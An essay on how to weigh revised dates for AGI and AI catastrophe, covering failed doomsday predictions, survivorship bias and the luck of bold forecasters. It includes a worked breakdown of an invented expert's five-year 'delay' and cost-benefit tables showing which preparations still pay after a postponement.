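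The November forecast may also never be tested, because it assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. In the same post, the forecasters urge the industry to pause. Anthropic's chief executive had called for slower progress in September, with support from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. If the companies do slow down and 2027 passes without the predicted events, the forecasters can fairly say that their condition was not met, and nobody will know whether the date was right.

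## How should a reader weigh a revised date for AGI or catastrophe?

A forecaster's date can move because the forecast uses a different milestone or statistic, or because time has passed. A reader should subtract these effects before treating the revision as news about AI. A reported five-year delay may shrink to about a year once they are removed. It is also a mistake to dismiss every predicted catastrophe because earlier predictions failed, or to trust whoever eventually gets a date right.

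### The argument from failed doomsdays

The argument is strongest when it rests on a long record. By the end of 2020, 48 of the apocalypse dates that Rode and Fischbeck collected had passed, and all of the predictions had failed. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a short record, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count, which gives the next such date a 1 in 50 (2%) chance of being right. That is a sensible starting point for someone who knows only that a stranger has predicted the year the world will end. It should perhaps be a little higher, because some people named several dates and their failures aren't independent.

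Many people argue from much less evidence. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, has written about an online thread in which someone argued that AI will be safe because people once feared coffee, which proved safe. Alexander couldn't see why this would persuade anyone, since everybody already knows that some fears prove groundless. We learn almost nothing when someone goes looking for a false alarm and finds one. Alexander admits that his own side argues the same way when it points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to start one.

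Some of his readers defended the coffee argument as a rule of thumb. One suggested that most threats come to nothing when the people announcing them would gain from being believed. This is a fair reason to doubt a source, and it applies to a company that warns about the AI it sells. Another reader replied, in effect, that false alarms tend to come from people who don't understand the subject, which hardly describes Geoffrey Hinton or Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers who developed modern AI.

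A third reader argued that predicted disasters usually don't happen and that real ones usually come unpredicted, so a prediction of AI doom should make us *less* worried. This could be true, but a list of failed predictions can't show it. Suppose that 100 disasters were possible in some period and 10 of them happened. People had predicted 45 of the 90 that didn't happen, and either 3 or 6 of the 10 that did:

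| Real disasters that people had predicted | Predicted disasters that happened | Unpredicted disasters that happened |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 3 of 48 (6%) | 7 of 52 (13%) |
| 6 of 10 | 6 of 51 (12%) | 4 of 49 (8%) |

About nine in ten predictions fail in both rows, but a prediction is reassuring in the first and a reason to worry in the second. To know which row describes our situation, we would need to count unpredicted disasters as well as failed predictions. Alexander doubts that anyone has made this comparison or could.

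How much weight a new date should get also depends on which earlier forecasts we compare it with. Comparing it with past apocalypse dates gives a 2% chance. But a prediction of advanced AI by 2030 is also a technology forecast, and Asterisk's review judged the 2016 survey's forecasts of AI milestones "just right" overall. If about half of such milestones arrive by their median date, the same prediction would get a 50% chance. A prediction of AI catastrophe belongs partly in both groups, because the technology must arrive and then cause a disaster, so it makes sense to judge the two parts separately.

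Whichever record a reader starts from, other evidence can change her estimate a lot. If she starts with a 2% chance of catastrophe and then sees evidence that is 20 times as likely when a catastrophe is coming as when one isn't, her estimate should rise to 29%.

A reader who learns that a source is unreliable should undo only the change that source made to her estimate. Suppose she puts the chance of AGI by 2035 at 20%, and raises it to 30% because an expert says it will come in 2030. If she discovers that the expert's dates are worthless, she should return to 20%. Many people go to zero instead, as if the expert's failures were evidence against AGI.

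### What survivors can observe

Rode pointed out that nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction. The paper *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* makes the same point about taking comfort from the earth's survival so far. Any observers who check will find that their species has survived, however dangerous the past was.

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a simple model to show that survivors tend to underestimate the risk of catastrophe. Suppose that 1,000 planets each have a 50% chance of a giant impact. Observers later appear on all 500 planets that escaped, but on only 50 of the 500 that were hit. Only 50 of the 550 planets with observers were hit, so the observers would estimate the risk at 9% instead of 50%.

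This helps a doomsday forecaster less than it may seem to. It doesn't make a forecast right if the date has passed and the world hasn't ended. It is also irrelevant to disasters that leave witnesses, such as famines, oil shortages and even the rapture, which would have left most people behind.

The effect matters only when someone argues that extinction forecasts never come true because none ever has, and even then its force is open to dispute. Someone who survives twenty rounds of Russian roulette, spinning the cylinder each time, should strongly suspect that the gun is empty, even though she could never have observed the other outcome. With one bullet in six chambers, she would have had only a 2.6% chance of surviving. Similarly, a person who has lived through twenty confident dates for the end of the world has learned something about how reliable the people who set them are.

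Researchers can sometimes avoid survivorship bias by using evidence that would exist whether or not people had survived. Craters on the moon record how often large objects hit it, and those impacts did not affect whether people survived on earth. We can't observe what AGI has done on other planets. But smaller failures of AI systems leave people alive to observe them, so they are better evidence about the risk than the fact that AI hasn't killed everyone.

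### Right at last

A source that keeps naming dates may eventually be right, and people will remember that date, but they probably shouldn't give the source much credit for it. Denrell and Fang argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement, which they define as low average accuracy over many forecasts.

One study used forecasts from July 2002 to July 2005 in the *Wall Street Journal*'s regular survey of about 50 economists. It counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average prediction (Keohane, 2011, *That guy who called the big one?*). The economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes were less accurate overall. The analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, missed the actual figures by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others (Denrell, 2013, *“Experts”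 Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*).

The economist Sung Won Sohn ranked first in the survey for 2005. He had visited a company that couldn't make enough $250 jeans to meet demand, concluded that people had money to spend, and raised his forecasts for growth and inflation when others expected both to weaken. In the two previous rankings he had come 43rd and 49th out of 55.

The explanation is that extreme outcomes are rare, so a forecaster who uses all the available information seldom predicts one. In NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Fang says that forecasters who overreact to signals make such predictions more often. Here is an invented case in which an extreme event happens in 10 years out of 100:

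| | Careful forecaster | Bold forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Years in which she predicts the event | 2 | 50 |
| Correct predictions of the event | 1 | 5 |
| False alarms | 1 | 45 |
| Events she missed | 9 | 5 |
| Total years wrong | 10 | 50 |

The bold forecaster has no skill, since she predicts the event in half of all years and correctly predicts half of the events. If the two types are equally common, someone who has just predicted the event correctly is five times as likely to be bold as careful. If people judge forecasters only by the disasters that happened, the best strategy is to predict disaster every year.

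The field study is small, with a few dozen economists over three years. Its result is also partly unavoidable, because anyone whose forecasts are often far from the average will have large errors when most outcomes are ordinary. But those errors are also why a few successes can mislead people who don't look at the misses. Denrell goes further and says that bold successes don't signal competence at all, and that even two are more likely to be a fluke. I expect that a forecaster who gets several bold predictions right and raises few false alarms would be an exception.

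The economist Nouriel Roubini became famous for warning in 2006 of the American housing crash. Keohane lists some of his later predictions that failed. In January 2009 Roubini said that oil would stay below $40 all year, but it ended the year just under $80. That March he expected the S&P 500 share index to fall below 600, but it closed the year above 1,115. Keohane chose these misses to make his case, so they aren't a full record, but people who knew only about the 2006 warning would have trusted Roubini too much.

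The weight a predicted date deserves depends heavily on how many tries the source has had. Suppose an event is sure to happen within twenty years and is equally likely in each two-year period. Someone who names one period has a 10% chance of being right by luck, while someone who says "within two years" every two years is certain to be right once. If Tesla's software works without supervision throughout the world in 2027, Elon Musk's latest date will be correct, after more than ten misses.

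### Reading a headline

Suppose that in January 2027 a newspaper prints the headline "Expert delays AI doom by five years". The article reports that two years ago she predicted 2028, and that she now predicts 2033. The expert is invented. This is the forecast she actually published in January 2025, for AI that can do any job a person can do remotely:

| Year | Chance in that year | Chance by the end of that year |
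|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5% | 5% |
| 2026 | 8% | 13% |
| 2027 | 12% | 25% |
| 2028 | 15% | 40% |
| 2029 | 10% | 50% |
| 2030 | 8% | 58% |
| 2031 | 6% | 64% |
| Later or never | 36% | |

A reader can check the headline in seven steps:

1. **Fix the event and its definition.** The expert's 2028 was for AI that can do any remote job. Her 2033 is for superintelligence, and neither date is for doom. Her new date for remote work is the end of 2031, so two of the five years come from switching events.
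2. **Find the probability attached to the old date.** She gave a 15% chance to 2028 itself and 40% to the event happening by the end of that year. She never thought it likely by then. The date also hasn't expired, so she has not yet missed it.
3. **Compare like statistics.** The year 2028 was her mode, but the end of 2031 is her median. Her old median was the end of 2029. This accounts for another year of the delay and leaves two.
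4. **Subtract the delay that waiting alone explains.** Two years have passed without the event, which rules out 13% of her original probability. Half of the remaining 87% is 43.5%, and her running total reaches 13% + 43.5% = 56.5% in October 2030. Waiting therefore explains about ten months.
5. **Ask what evidence moved the rest.** She tracks 100 remote jobs, of which AI can now do 40. She had expected AI to master 16 more each year, which would complete the list in October 2030. Last year it mastered only 12, and at that rate it will finish at the end of 2031. This explains the remaining fourteen months.
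6. **Check whether she has ever moved the other way.** In 2023 she brought her median forward from 2040 to 2030, so she doesn't simply postpone the event whenever it gets close.
7. **Look at her nearer predictions.** She made ten predictions for 2026 and gave each a 70% chance. Four came true. If the predictions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would do that badly only about 5% of the time.

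The five years divide up like this:

| Source of the delay | Length |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence replaced remote-work AI | 2 years |
| A median replaced a mode | 1 year |
| Two years passed without the event | 10 months |
| AI progressed more slowly than she had expected | 14 months |

Only the last row contains new information about AI. If a reader has already allowed for the two quiet years in her own forecast and gives this expert a third of the weight, she should postpone her date by about five months.

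Real headlines also get the first step wrong. In January 2026, newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed the end of the world, but HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* noted that his new forecast gave no date for it.

The fifth step is harder when the expert is known for an unusual view. Beshears and Milkman found that company earnings analysts whose quarterly forecasts were far from the consensus and proved wrong then moved their annual forecasts less in the direction of the news than analysts close to the consensus did. On average, this made them less accurate. The study found no sign that analysts had a financial incentive to be stubborn. If the same is true of people who forecast AI, experts known for an unusually early or late date will probably revise it too little when new evidence contradicts it.

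Readers can easily give the sixth step too much weight. The forecasters behind *AI 2027* moved their dates both ways and probably still overshot.

The seventh step depends on how someone grades the predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) group similar predictions together to get their headline figure of about 65% of the predicted pace. Counting each prediction separately gives an average of 75% and a median of 84%. They think grouping is the better method, and they deserve credit for headlining the lowest figure. Still, they graded their own predictions, and a reader who wanted to make the scenario look better could quote the 84% instead.

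In the invented case, the ten predictions for 2026 aren't independent either, because a single slow year for AI could make several fail at once. Her poor score may therefore reflect the same news as the fifth step. A reader shouldn't postpone the date a second time because of the score unless the failed predictions concerned something else.

### Which preparations still pay?

A later date usually changes fewer decisions than people expect. Suppose that in January 2026 a forecaster's median for AGI is the end of 2028, and she gives it a 35% chance of arriving within two years. In January 2027 her median is the end of 2031, and she gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within the next two years.

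A company that trusts her is considering four preparations. Each is worth buying if it costs less than the chance of AGI within two years multiplied by what it would save if AGI arrives by then. The amounts are in thousands of dollars, and the example assumes for simplicity that the preparations save nothing if AGI takes longer.

| Preparation | Cost | Saving if AGI comes within two years | Expected saving at 35% | Expected saving at 20% | Does it pay? |
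|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate a way out of a long office lease | 10 | 200 | 70 | 40 | Yes, still |
| Protect key systems against AI-run cyberattacks | 30 | 200 | 70 | 40 | Yes, still |
| Retrain half the staff to supervise AI | 60 | 240 | 84 | 48 | Not any more |
| Stop hiring trainees | 150 | 300 | 105 | 60 | It never did |

The revision changes the decision only for the retraining, which costs 25% of what it might save. Anything that costs less than 20% of its possible saving is still worthwhile, and anything that costs more than 35% wasn't worthwhile even under the earlier forecast.

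The company might still keep the retraining, even though it now loses 12 on average, because cancelling the programme and starting it again could easily cost more. AI forecasters moved their dates years later and then years earlier within about twelve months, so a company that reversed its plans after each update would waste a lot of money.

A postponement can even make slow preparation more attractive. Suppose a government is considering a three-year programme to train inspectors for AI systems, which costs 50 and saves 100 if AGI arrives after the inspectors are ready. Under both the old and new forecasts, AGI has a 90% chance of arriving eventually. Under the old forecast, a programme starting in January 2026 had a 50% chance of finishing after AGI arrived and a 40% chance of finishing before. Its expected saving was therefore 40, less than its cost. If the new forecast puts the chance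 of AGI arriving before the end of 2029 at 30%, a programme starting in January 2027 has a 60% chance of finishing before AGI arrives. Its expected saving is 60, more than its cost.

In this case, the delay of AGI is the reason to start training inspectors, though a newspaper reader who hears about the delay may conclude that inspectors can wait.

### Dates for a catastrophe

A date for catastrophe needs more care than a date for AGI because it depends on more things. Even if a catastrophe would follow AGI immediately, we have to multiply two chances:

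chance of catastrophe by a date = chance of AGI by that date × chance that AGI leads to catastrophe

| Chance that AGI leads to catastrophe | If AGI has a 35% chance within two years | If AGI has a 20% chance within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8% | 1% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 2% |
| 50% | 17.5% | 10% |

Postponing AGI cuts the risk by less than half in each row. The risk is five times as high in the third row as in the second, and informed people disagree by at least that much about how likely AGI is to be disastrous. A reader deciding how worried to be may therefore learn more from a forecaster's reasons for expecting a catastrophe than from her latest date.

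Many forecasters also have no median date for a catastrophe. If someone thinks that AGI has a 10% chance of ever leading to one, there is no year by which she thinks a catastrophe is 50% likely, so she has no median date to postpone. She might still say when a catastrophe would probably come if it came at all. A newspaper that prints this year without the condition makes it look as if she expects a catastrophe.

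AGI might also arrive long before it could do much harm. In one ending of *AI 2027*, AI has killed everyone by mid-2030, roughly three years after it automates coding. Malcolm Murray, an expert on managing AI risks quoted by HotNews.ro, expects enormous inertia in the real world to delay any complete change in society. If he is right, a forecaster could have good reason to postpone her catastrophe date without changing her AGI date.

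A later AGI date can lower the chance of a catastrophe as well as delay it, if people use the extra time for safety research. Suppose AGI has a 90% chance of arriving eventually, and a few more years of this research would cut the chance that it leads to catastrophe from 10% to 8%. The total risk would then fall from 9% to 7.2%. That benefit disappears if people relax because the date has moved.

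Warnings can also change the outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives a catastrophe a 20% chance by 2035 if companies carry on as they are, and 5% if they slow down. If she thinks there is a 50% chance of a slowdown, her overall estimate is 12.5%. If the companies then slow down and 2035 passes safely, readers should judge her by the 5% estimate, not the 20%. AGI dates also depend on how people react, but people who warn of a catastrophe usually want to prevent it, so an effective warning is more likely to look like a false alarm.

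Forecasters can abuse this as an excuse, and it can be hard to tell when they do. Before 2000, programmers spent years fixing software that might fail when the year changed from 99 to 00. Very little went wrong, and some people now cite the episode as a case of experts crying wolf. One of Alexander's readers recalled that about half of small businesses had done nothing to prepare, and that he had expected them to suffer, but they hardly did. Another reader suggested that their software vendors had fixed the problem for them. We can't tell from the quiet New Year alone whether the warnings were justified. It would be easier if forecasters said in advance what should go wrong wherever people ignore the warning.
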